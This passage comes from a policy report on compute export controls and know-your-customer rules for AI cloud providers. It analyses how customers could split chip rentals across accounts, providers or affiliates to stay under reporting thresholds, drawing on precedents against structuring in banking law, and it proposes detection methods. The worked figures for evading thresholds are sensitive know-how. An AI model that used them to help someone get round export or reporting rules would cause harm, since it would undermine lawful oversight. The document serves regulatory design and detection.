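BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its publication. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as evidence that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce stood in the way of action on Megaspeed and chip exports. Commerce must now process the licences and investigate violations under a rule that, if McGuire is right, it did not want.

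The government also skipped the usual public comment period. Johnson reports that Commerce cited its authority under the 2018 export-control statute. Chinese companies therefore had no time to sign new contracts under the old rules, but industry also had no chance to point out the ambiguity over aggregation before the rule took effect.

Analysts who favour tighter controls have generally welcomed the rule but worried about its reach. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate, expects the new country licences to make smuggling through Southeast Asia harder and to push smugglers towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial* calls the rule the biggest step in technology controls of Trump's second term. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could double the ratio of American computing capacity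 to the compute available to Chinese companies, from six to twelve in 2027. That scenario also assumes the government stops chip smuggling and reverses its approval of H200 sales to China, so the rule alone would achieve less. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy is more likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

How much renting will stop is also unclear. In an early December report that Rogelberg cites, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects large Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. Those companies could be counting on licences, the exemption for recommender systems or weak enforcement, but the forecast was made only two weeks after the rule took effect and is weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

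Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. The Bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support his reading of the law, although they predate modern AI and do not address whether the policy was wise. Huang also testified that there was "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and having them. Nvidia profits from both sales and rentals, but if Huang is right, a government that restricts sales has the same reason to restrict rentals.

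The law firm Wiley thinks the Bureau has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely overturned it. Providers therefore face two sets of rules for the same service, depending on who the customer is and where the chips are. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, expects major effects across many industries and urges companies to review their customer checks and contracts while there is still time to comment.

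### California's bill and the laws of other countries

California came closer than any other American state to imposing a general know-your-customer duty with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required companies operating large computing clusters to run checks before a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. They would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Each time a repeat customer used that much compute, they would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment. They would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request and maintain the ability to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

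These duties applied equally to American and foreign customers. In that respect the bill was closer to Egan and Heim's proposal than any federal measure has been. But it defined a cluster as machines with very fast connections that could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster a quarter of the size could finish the same run in less than four months, and its operator would have had no duty to check any customers.

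Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. In 2025, California's legislature returned to the subject with SB 53, which kept duties for developers but dropped those for cluster operators. No other state appears to have required compute providers to identify customers based on how much AI computing they buy, either.

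The European Union takes the same approach. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, but the AI Act places no matching duty on the company renting out the chips. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage their own security risks and report serious incidents. It also requires companies that register domain names to verify the details of the people registering them, but renting a large cluster triggers no comparable check. Britain's security rules for cloud companies also concern the provider's own systems, and Parliament has not set a compute threshold for identifying customers.

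Malaysia, where many of the data centres at issue are, has since July 2025 required a permit to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country. The requirement helps the authorities trace hardware, but it doesn't apply to foreign companies that use the chips over the internet, because they don't move any chips.

China comes closest to checking every customer's identity. Its Cybersecurity Law requires users of internet access, domain registration and several other online services to give their real identities, and its Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires internet companies to check their customers' identities and turn away those who refuse. In practice, the large Chinese cloud companies ask for an identity document or business licence before renting out a server on the mainland. These laws are meant much more for state control of the internet than for oversight of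 AI training, and they don't require a report when a customer trains a large model. They set no compute threshold, so a customer cannot avoid the identity check by renting fewer chips.

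## Splitting purchases to stay below the threshold

Outside China, most rules aimed at large users of AI compute rely on a published threshold, and a customer who wants to avoid attention can try to stay under it. Banks have dealt with the same behaviour for decades, and American lawmakers needed several attempts to write a workable rule against it.

### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s, but many ignored this rule until the Bank of Boston was penalized in 1985 for failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks. As reporting improved, more people began structuring, which means splitting transactions to stay below the threshold. For example, a person could deposit $9,000 at each of five banks, $45,000 in total, without triggering a report.

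Courts at first disagreed about whether such a customer had broken the law, because the duty to report fell on the bank. Congress settled the question by making structuring a crime in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which Egan and Heim credit with creating the offence, only widened it, for instance to cover the reports that shops and other businesses file on large cash payments.

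The offence depends on intent, which has proved hard to define. In one case, a gambler, Waldemar Ratzlaf, took $100,000 in cash to a Reno casino to pay a debt and learned that the casino would have to report the payment. He instead went to local banks and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

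The IRS has also enforced the law against structuring on people who were not hiding anything. In 2013 it seized more than $35,000 from a Michigan grocery whose owners made frequent small deposits because their insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash. They got the money back. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that about nine in ten involved money from a legal source. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

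Banks must add up all the cash they know one person has deposited, or withdrawn, at any branch on the same business day. They must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, including any that appear designed to avoid the cash report. These rules don't let a bank see deposits at other banks, but FinCEN receives all the reports and can compare them. No agency receives similar reports from compute providers.

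### Bunching below a line

Economists call an unusual concentration of people or firms just below a threshold "bunching." To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the counts further from the threshold, use the curve to estimate how many people or firms would be near the threshold if it did not exist, and compare that estimate with the actual count.

In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (*Under the Radar*, 2018) found a clear excess of firms reporting just under that figure. The effect was stronger in industries whose sales leave a better paper trail, which gives the monitors more to check. In France, where several labour regulations begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found many more firms with 49 employees than with 50. But Kleven and Waseem found that many Pakistani taxpayers stayed above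 a tax threshold even when declaring slightly less income would have left them with more money after tax.

A government could look for bunching among compute customers without learning who they are. Suppose it expected 100 customers between 90 and 100 percent of the threshold and found 140. It could conclude that about 40 were holding their use down or splitting it. It could not tell which 40, and a customer picked at random from the group would probably be innocent. The government would need figures for individual customers, with names removed, because the regional totals that Heim and Egan suggested collecting every six months would not reveal bunching. Standard cluster sizes such as 512 or 1,024 chips also create their own peaks, and at a threshold as high as 10^26 FLOP there may be too few customers to fit a curve.

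### Four ways to divide a purchase

In their 2023 proposal, Egan and Heim warned that structuring in AI could mean splitting a large project into smaller ones, each below the reporting threshold. A customer can also keep the project whole and divide the purchase among several accounts, providers or companies. These four methods differ in what they require of the customer and in who can notice them.

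Splitting a purchase across several accounts at one provider adds little expense but conceals little. The customer may lose its volume discount and have to accept chips in different parts of a data centre, without fast connections between them. If the provider verifies identities, each account also needs a different person or company behind it. The provider holds the records for all the accounts, so it can notice when they share a payment method or contact person. If the chips are working on the same model, the provider may also see them exchanging data, which is how Huawei's engineers sorted chips into jobs. A rule to counter this kind of splitting adds together all accounts under common control and compares the total with the threshold. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for detecting one entity posing as several customers, and they think providers probably do this already to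 stop people from getting round their terms of service.

A customer needs no false identity to use several providers, and many companies do so to get better prices, to guard against failures or because no single provider has enough chips free. The customer has to negotiate several contracts, adapt its software to different systems and move large amounts of data between them. Each provider sees a real company placing a believable medium-sized order, so the splitting becomes visible only when someone compares the providers' records. Egan and Heim propose that the providers do this, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They cite as an encouraging precedent a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A rule could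 also require customers to declare what they rent elsewhere, much as Egan and Heim propose requiring them to disclose subletting.

Buying through related companies or a reseller costs more. Each company needs directors, accounts and a bank willing to take it on, and a reseller charges a margin and learns who the real customer is. These arrangements also leave traces in ownership records and payments. A rule can counter this method by adding up purchases by beneficial owner or ultimate parent. This differs from the parent test in US export controls, which determines whether a company needs a licence but does not add its purchases to those of its sister companies. The parent test has also caused trouble. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quotes the former official Chris McGuire, who said in May 2026 that a loophole had let overseas subsidiaries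 of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. The export bureau replied that the requirement had been in place since 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule adds up capacity by site or group of linked sites, not by parent company. If four subsidiaries of one Beijing company each rent 500 H100s at different data centres that are not linked, no site exceeds the limit, although the parent controls a total of 31.7 million TPP.

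A customer can also divide the project itself, by training a model in stages or training several smaller models that contribute to the final one. Training in consecutive stages takes longer, which is a disadvantage when competitors are releasing new models every few months. The provider might notice a series of similar rentals, or see that the customer begins by loading a large saved model. Egan and Heim also propose that providers check whether a customer's purchases have outgrown the project it described. California's SB 53, which applies to developers, counts later fine-tuning and other substantial changes towards the model's total. A compute provider could keep a running total over a year or more instead of starting again with each contract, but it would still have to ask the customer whether two jobs trained the same model.

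Splitting compute purchases is not generally an offence, because there is no general duty for the customer to evade. The export regulations, however, prohibit acting with intent to evade them, so a company that split its rentals to avoid the November 2026 licence could be in violation even if each part was below the limit. As with the Michigan grocery's deposits, the pattern alone would not be enough to prove intent.

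### Five blocks or forty-three

The number of parts a customer needs depends on how far its project exceeds the threshold. If a provider had to check anyone using 10^25 FLOP, a customer planning to use 1.5×10^25 could stay below the threshold with two equal parts, but a run the size of Grok 4's (5×10^26) would need more than fifty. Splitting is therefore easiest for projects just over the threshold and hardest for the very large projects that Egan and Heim most wanted governments to see.

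A block of about 760 H100s, at just under 12 million TPP, falls below the capacity limit in the November 2026 rule. In 90 days of 16-bit training at 40 percent utilisation, it performs 2.33×10^24 FLOP. The table gives the number of such blocks needed for runs of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Blocks for 10^25 FLOP | Blocks for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 16-bit | 5 | 43 |
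| 90 days, 16-bit, with 20% of the work lost to splitting | 6 | 54 |
| 90 days, 8-bit | 3 | 22 |
| 270 days, 16-bit | 2 | 15 |

These numbers combine thresholds from different laws, so they do not describe a way around any existing law. The 12 million limit applies to data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries, while 10^25 is a threshold for developers in the EU and 10^26 for developers in California. Other customers have no reason to rent in blocks of this size. Dividing the chips among 43 providers would not get a California developer under the threshold, because the law there counts all the operations that went into the model, wherever they took place.

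Still, 43 blocks would be much easier to detect than five. At IFP's 2025 price for H200s, each block would cost about $4.6 million for 90 days. Five orders placed with five different providers would attract little notice. Forty-three would cost almost $200 million and occupy some 33,000 chips, and if the customer spread them over ten providers, at least one provider would receive five or more. All the orders would probably start at about the same time and be for similar chips.

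Suppose a provider has a 5 percent chance of noticing something wrong with any one block. If the chances are independent, the chance that some provider notices is 23 percent for five blocks and 89 percent for 43. The chances would not be fully independent, because a convincing set of papers that got the customer past one provider would probably work at others. But discovering one block would give investigators a lead to the rest. More people would also know about a larger scheme, and Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, as American law already does for money laundering.

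### Training across separate sites

Blocks in different places are useful only if the customer can combine their work. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the results of one step take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is fast for a link between companies but far slower than the links inside a cluster, would take almost 11 minutes to transfer them. Meta's 16,384 chips could calculate a step in about six seconds, so with such a connection they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

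In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this called DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and then the groups combine their changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the same cluster would calculate for about 50 minutes and then wait for 11, which cuts the time lost to waiting from 99 percent to 18 percent. Compressing the data, or sending it while the chips continue to work, reduces the wait further. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the finished model may be somewhat worse for the same compute. DeepMind later found that this penalty grows with the number of groups and shrinks as models get larger.

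Several developers have since trained complete language models over the public internet. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run used about 6×10^22 FLOP. Communication took up about 4 percent of the chips' time when all of them were in the United States and 17 percent when they were on different continents. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, followed in March 2026. It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Its developers described it as the largest run of this kind to date and reported spending about 6 percent of the time on communication.

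That is eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but only a fifth of what one block of 760 H100s could do in 90 days. These runs therefore do not show that a customer could combine 43 blocks, or even five, over ordinary connections. Five large blocks might in some ways be easier to combine than the many small groups in these experiments, because there would be fewer copies to reconcile. Losses of 6 to 17 percent would add only a few blocks to the 43. If the method works at larger scale, inefficiency alone will not discourage anyone from using it.

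Much larger runs have used several data centres at once, but under one company's control. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple sites in synchrony. It reported that its chips were calculating 93.4 percent of the time during the run for the Pro version, and that the rest was lost mainly to recovering from hardware failures. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network joining new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same job. Unlike a customer renting from unrelated providers, these companies own the sites and control fast fibre between them. The November 2026 rule's provision on linked data centres covers sites that operate as one system like this, but it is much less clear that it covers two unrelated sites connected only by a customer's own software.

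Splitting a run also makes its network traffic more visible. Ordinary training sends little data out of the cluster, but training one model across several providers requires exchanging large files at regular intervals. A provider can measure that traffic without reading it, although developers keep finding ways to compress it. Reinforcement learning also needs fewer exchanges, since most of the machines only generate text.

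### Few customers near the line?

Egan and Heim had reason not to worry much about customers near the threshold, because they expected most customers to use very little compute and a few frontier developers to use vastly more. Compute needs differ by factors of ten or more between kinds of AI work, and only a handful of companies could pay for the largest runs. Almost every customer would therefore either pass the threshold from the start or never come close, and alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would flag few ordinary businesses.

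This was a fair description of a threshold at GPT-4's level in 2023, but it has become less accurate as more developers have reached that scale. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Smaller runs, such as those for ESM3 and DeepSeek's V3, fill the range below 10^25. These models leave no obvious gap in the middle of the range, but they are well known and not a sample of cloud customers, many of whom never publish what they train.

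Egan and Heim expected the number of customers above the threshold to grow, because the compute used for training was doubling every six to twelve months. A developer whose needs double every year would go from a quarter of the threshold to the full threshold in two years, spending the second year between 50 and 100 percent of it. If there were many such developers, the alerts would mostly flag growing companies that were not trying to avoid reporting.

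The rapid growth of neoclouds is weak evidence that medium-sized customers are multiplying, because neoclouds also sell to very large companies. Microsoft alone accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

The two-cluster argument also depends on where the threshold is. Relatively few companies will pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But reaching the 12 million TPP limit takes only about 760 H100s, which would cost about $19 million to rent for a year at IFP's price for H200s. Many medium-sized companies could afford that, so there is no reason to expect a gap around this limit.

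Even where the two clusters exist, Egan and Heim's argument describes demand before anyone has reacted to the rule. Spanish firms had no special reason to earn just under €6 million until the tax authorities chose that figure. How strongly compute customers would react depends on what happens above the threshold. An honest company that has to hand over ownership papers it already gave its bank would gain little by splitting a project, since splitting would slow the work. A company that expects to lose access altogether would accept much more delay and expense. A threshold that triggers an identity check should therefore produce less bunching among ordinary customers than one that triggers a licence requirement. However, the customers who do split purchases to avoid the check are more likely to be the ones it was meant to find.

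### The exception for small chip orders

In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to write a detailed limit that buyers could not easily avoid by splitting their purchases. It never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it. The rule would have capped most countries' imports of advanced chips through 2027 at the equivalent of 49,901 H100s each, according to Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Small orders would not have counted towards the cap. Under the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), any one recipient in an eligible country could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,699 H100s, without a licence.

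The annual limit applied to a recipient's combined shipments from all exporters. Before each sale, the recipient had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the Bureau within 30 days of shipping. Exporters also had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and recipients had to notify the Bureau when they reached the limit. Sales through distributors did not qualify. A buyer who tried to double its allowance by ordering from two suppliers would have had to sign a false certificate, which the Bureau could have detected by comparing the certificates.

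Two sister companies could apparently have avoided this obstacle under the small-order exception by each buying 1,699 H100s and each signing a truthful certificate. The Bureau defined the recipient as the entity that owned the chips, and it did not mention combining affiliates' purchases when it explained the exception. It did count by corporate group elsewhere in the same rule. Large companies with a special authorisation had to keep most of their computing power in trusted countries, and that calculation included all their subsidiaries and parents.

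The allowance also renewed every January. One company could have bought 5,097 H100s under the exception between 2025 and 2027, so ten related companies that each bought the maximum would have matched their country's entire allocation without drawing on it. The Bureau described the permitted amount as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models", which is true of a short training run. Over a full year, however, one year's allowance of 1,699 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would perform about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, close to outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute.

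Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that the exception created a smuggling risk because orders worth about $40 million could go ahead without review. It asked the government to lower the limit but didn't propose a figure. It also warned that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries to evade export controls. Together, these concerns imply that several related companies could each claim the exception, though the comment doesn't say so explicitly. Anthropic supported the rule overall and competes with the Chinese developers that the rule would have constrained.

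A lower limit would have forced buyers using shell companies to set up more of them, but it would also have affected universities and ordinary businesses. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended keeping small quantities of chips easy to obtain, although it wanted stronger action against smuggling. Even a fixed limit would have become tighter for legitimate buyers over time. Harithas calculated that a TPP allowance equal to 1,700 H100s would cover fewer than 500 of Nvidia's GB300s. The permitted computing performance would stay the same, but as customers came to expect more compute, more of them would reach a limit that looked generous in 2025.

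Adding together the purchases of companies with the same ultimate owner would have addressed the problem more directly, and an independent university could have kept its full allowance. But the recipient's certificate would also have had to cover its affiliates, and a company set up to conceal its owner would have had every reason to leave them out.

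## How linked customers can be recognised

A rule that counts a company's affiliates works only if somebody can find the affiliates the company has left out. A provider can start with its own accounts, whose records it already holds. Finding a customer who has used several providers requires a duty to count related purchases together and a way to compare records across providers.

### Inside one provider

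Suppose five companies rent chips from the same provider and each uses 30 percent of the threshold. Each has passed the light identity check with genuine papers. If one person controls all five, the real customer is using 150 percent of the threshold, and the provider should have run the full check.

The provider's files contain each company's owners, directors, address and bank account, as well as its cloud account's administrators and the internet addresses they log in from. The provider can treat each cloud account as a point and draw a line between any two that share one of these details. If the first two companies pay from the same bank account, the second and third have the same administrator, and similar links join the rest, all five form a chain, even though the first and last share none of these details.

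The provider has to weigh a shared detail by how rare it is among its customers. Unrelated companies seldom pay from the same bank account, but thousands may use the address of the same company formation agent. If the provider gave that address as much weight as a shared bank account, it would wrongly treat hundreds of unrelated companies as one customer.

Timing and paperwork can also reveal a common organiser. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use, notes that after a customer has split cash elsewhere, a bank may see money orders with consecutive numbers, in the same handwriting, each for less than the reporting limit. Compute customers might leave similar traces, such as company registration numbers a few digits apart, or five orders for the same chips in the same week. One account may also start work whenever another stops.

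Cloud companies already look for duplicate accounts, because some people open several to collect free credits or to return after a ban. Companies that sell access to finished models do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes to DeepSeek a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude models, spread over accounts with shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but it says industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some of the campaigns it investigated. A provider would have much less activity to compare if five companies each signed one contract and trained for three months, so it would have to rely more on ownership and payment records.

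Honest customers also share details. A university's laboratories have the same address and finance office, and the start-ups in an incubator may all use the same lawyer. If the provider wrongly links such customers, they have to answer a question and may have an order delayed. The provider can record their explanation so that its software doesn't flag the same link every month.

### Counting related purchases together

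Recognising that customers are linked achieves little unless a rule requires the provider to act on it. Banks have such a rule. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires them to count cash transactions that different people make on one person's behalf towards that person's daily total.

Companies with a common owner are harder to classify as linked or independent. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank can set the presumption aside if the businesses have the same staff and address, or if one repeatedly pays another's bills. In FinCEN's example, a bank knows that two companies share an owner and an address and continually mix their funds. When one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank must report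 a combined $11,000.

A compute rule could copy most of this, except for the single-day window. Training takes weeks or months, so the provider would have to add up purchases over something like a year. The rule could also reverse the presumption and treat commonly owned customers as one customer unless they show that their projects are separate. A person who owns a bakery and a garage has ordinary reasons to bank their takings separately, but few groups need several subsidiaries that each rent hundreds of advanced chips. A conglomerate whose car maker and hospital business both rent chips would have to explain itself, probably once. That burden is modest if crossing the threshold leads only to an identity check, but if it leads to a licence requirement, the group could lose months even though its projects are unrelated.

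The drafters would also have to decide how much common ownership makes two customers related. Under the 25 percent test used for beneficial owners, twelve start-ups would count as one customer if the same investor held 30 percent of each, even if they competed with each other. A 50 percent test would keep them separate, but it would miss a person who holds 45 percent of each of five companies and has associates hold the rest.

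US export controls offer a partial model for recognising linked customers. Under the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended for a year in November 2025, a foreign company at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List faces the same restrictions as its owners. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls* explains that the owners' stakes count "individually or in aggregate", so two listed owners with 25 percent each are enough. The calculation determines whether one company is restricted and does not add up what several companies buy. But a compute rule could similarly combine the stakes of people who act together, then add up the purchases of every company the group controls.

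Adding up compute by project would cover customers with no common owner. If five unrelated companies each rent chips to train parts of the same model, the rule would count their compute together, as if they were one customer. This fits the purpose of a training-compute threshold better, and it would not combine the conglomerate's car maker and hospital. But it would combine two universities that openly train a model together. The main difficulty is proving that customers share a project, since the provider mostly has to rely on what they say. The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by adding up linked data centres instead, which an operator can identify from its own network.

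A bank has to combine transactions only if it knows they are related. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* gives the example of a customer who takes $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day and asks both to wire it to the same person. The company knows about both payments, although neither agent knows about the other's. Compute resellers are in the same position as the agents. The provider whose chips they rent out can add up a customer's purchases across resellers only if the resellers pass on their customers' names.

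A knowledge test is fair to companies that have been deceived, but it also gives companies a reason not to investigate. A compute rule could reduce that incentive by requiring every sizeable customer, when it signs a contract, to declare its affiliates and any compute it rents elsewhere.

### Keeping records below the reporting line

A government can also require providers to keep records on customers below the reporting threshold. American banks, for example, must identify anyone who pays between $3,000 and $10,000 in cash for cashier's cheques, money orders and similar instruments. Congress wanted to catch people who bought several instruments for less than $10,000 each.

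The first version of this rule worked poorly. From August 1990, banks had to record every such sale in a central chronological log. The Department of the Treasury's *Amendments to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1994) found that investigators seldom asked for the logs. The rule had set no format, so somebody had to retrieve the entries by hand and type them into a computer, and investigators usually had better leads from informants and reports of suspicious transactions. The Treasury abolished the central log and shortened the list of required details, but banks still had to identify buyers, keep the records for five years and treat several purchases as one if they knew of them. The advisory group it consulted included banks, which wanted less paperwork, but the investigators' lack of interest in the logs was a good reason to abolish them anyway.

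Suppose the full check on compute customers begins at 10^25 FLOP and record keeping begins at 10^24. A customer who used 10^24 FLOP would have spent about $2 million at IFP's 2025 price for H200s, so it could afford to supply the names of its owners and affiliates. The provider would keep these records and send them to the government only if an investigator asked. A project of 1.5×10^25 FLOP could get below the upper threshold by splitting into two parts, but it would need at least sixteen to get below both, each with a company, a bank account and somebody to answer for it.

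Providers' billing records are already digital, so providers would avoid the worst problems banks had with paper logs. They would still need to record owners and payment sources in a common format, or investigators would again spend their time converting files from one company's format to another's. Some customers would also try to stay below the lower threshold. FFIEC observes that people sometimes keep their purchases under $3,000 to avoid showing identification.

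### Banning the split

Unlike these two duties, the ban on structuring reaches a customer who spreads purchases over several banks that don't know about one another. The definition quoted by FFIEC covers transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days" if their purpose is to evade the report, so no single deposit has to come near $10,000. eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* also forbids customers from causing a bank to fail to file a report or to file one with a material omission or misstatement.

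A similar ban for compute would make the customer responsible for purchases that no provider could have connected. It would serve as a deterrent and let prosecutors bring a charge once a message or an employee had revealed the plan, but it would not help anyone find the linked purchases.

The ban would have to depend on the customer's purpose, and FFIEC warns banks against inferring purpose from a pattern alone. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, the bank should look into the nature of the transactions and the history of the account before deciding whether they are suspicious, rather than assume structuring. A ban applied this way would burden honest compute customers little, though a cautious one might keep a note of why it had divided an order.

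### Comparing customers across providers

Suppose the five companies now rent from five different providers. A government could give each sizeable customer a registration number and require the customer to present it whenever it rented chips. Providers would report use under that number, which would make it simple to add up one company's purchases. Finance already uses a similar code, the legal entity identifier, which has 20 characters and can be linked to the codes of a company's parents. Companies obtain it from accredited issuers, and a compute registry could adopt the same codes. But five shell companies could each obtain a genuine code, so the registry would still depend on what they said about their owners.

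Providers could instead send periodic reports on their medium-sized customers to one authority, which would do the matching. Customers would not have to register for anything new, and the authority could search for shared owners and bank accounts as well as repeated company names. It would need staff who could sort out misspelt names and incomplete files. It would also hold a list of who was renting how much compute and where, which would be valuable to foreign intelligence services and competitors.

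Banking has a narrower arrangement, in which FinCEN can send banks the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their records and report any matches. If Commerce could do this with compute providers, most customers' details would stay with their provider. But Commerce would need to suspect someone first, and records are often compared in order to find a suspect.

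Providers could also compare their customer lists directly, but they would have to find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

### Matching two lists without exchanging them

Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties learn which entries appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Exchanging scrambled names would not keep the lists private, because company names are public. A provider could scramble every name in a national company register the same way and see which results appeared on its rival's list.

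One common form of the technique adds a secret key for each provider. Suppose provider A has the customers Alder, Birch and Cedar, and provider B has Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. Both use an agreed public formula to turn each name into a number. Provider A secretly chooses the power 3 as its key, and provider B chooses the power 5. After raising a number to a power, they divide by 23 and keep the remainder. Cedar's number is 4, so provider A calculates 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18.

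Provider A sends its three results to B, which raises them to the fifth power and returns them in the same order. B sends its results to A, which raises them to the third power. Every number has now been raised to both powers, and it makes no difference which was applied first, because (x^3)^5 and (x^5)^3 are both x^15.

| Customer | Listed by | Starting number | After the listing provider's power | After both powers |
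|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | A | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Birch | A | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Cedar | A | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Cedar | B | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Dogwood | B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Elm | B | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Provider A finds a 3 in both final sets. It knows that its own 3 came from Cedar, so Cedar must also be B's customer. From the 8 and the 6, A learns only that B has two other customers. With numbers this small, A could try every possible power until it found B's secret. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can do this in practice.

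Each provider learns from a match that Cedar also rents from a competitor. In this simple form, each also learns the length of the other's list, but not how much Cedar rents in total, which is the figure needed to apply the threshold. More elaborate versions can add up the amounts attached to matched names. If Cedar uses 60 percent of the threshold at A and 70 percent at B, the providers could learn that the total is 130 percent without seeing each other's figures.

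The method assumes that both providers list the customer in the same way. "Cedar Ltd" and "Cedar Limited" produce unrelated numbers, so matching registration numbers would work better. If the person behind Cedar rents from B through a second company called Juniper, the registration numbers will also differ and the comparison will miss the link. Comparing owners' passport numbers or bank accounts might connect the two companies, but both comparisons will fail if Juniper has a nominee owner and its own bank account. The cryptography protects honest customers' privacy well, but it finds only links that the identity check has already recorded.

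A provider could also abuse the exchange by adding prospective customers to its own list to learn which of them already rent from its rival. To prevent this, an outside body could confirm that each entry is a real account before the comparison.

### What competitors may tell each other

This kind of abuse is one reason antitrust law matters here. Two providers that knew which customers they shared, and how much each customer rented, could agree not to compete for each other's business or could coordinate their prices. American law prohibits such agreements. Exchanging sensitive information can be evidence of one, and can itself be unlawful if it harms competition.

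In the 2014 policy statement that Egan and Heim cite as a precedent, the two antitrust agencies reasoned that information about cyber threats is usually technical, such as the signature of a malicious program or an attacker's internet address, and differs from information about prices or business plans. A warning that accounts at several providers use the same stolen identity would fit this reasoning quite well, but a list of large customers and their chip-hours would not, because a sales department could use it.

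The providers could therefore have a separate body make the comparison. It would tell the government about any customer whose total crossed the threshold and tell the providers nothing. Egan and Heim recommend that the Commerce Department work with the two antitrust agencies on guidance, and note that Congress could provide statutory protection if guidance was not enough. Both have been done elsewhere. In 2015, a year after the policy statement, Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. Banks that register with FinCEN are protected from civil liability when they share information about suspected money laundering.

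AI companies have begun to share some information without such a law. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three rivals were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect customers who copied their models' output in breach of the terms of service. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, still cites model copying as a case where fear of antitrust law deters useful cooperation. It notes that formal advice from the two agencies often takes months, and that the forum does not include SpaceXAI or any start-up.

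Gaps in membership would matter even more for compute. If the largest cloud companies compared their customers but neoclouds and resellers did not take part, the exchange would miss any customer who used a neocloud or reseller. Mandatory reports to a single authority would cover small providers too, and would avoid most of the antitrust problem because competitors would not share information with each other. For these two reasons, central reporting looks like the better design, provided the government can protect the data and has people to analyse it.

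### Five linked customers among ten thousand

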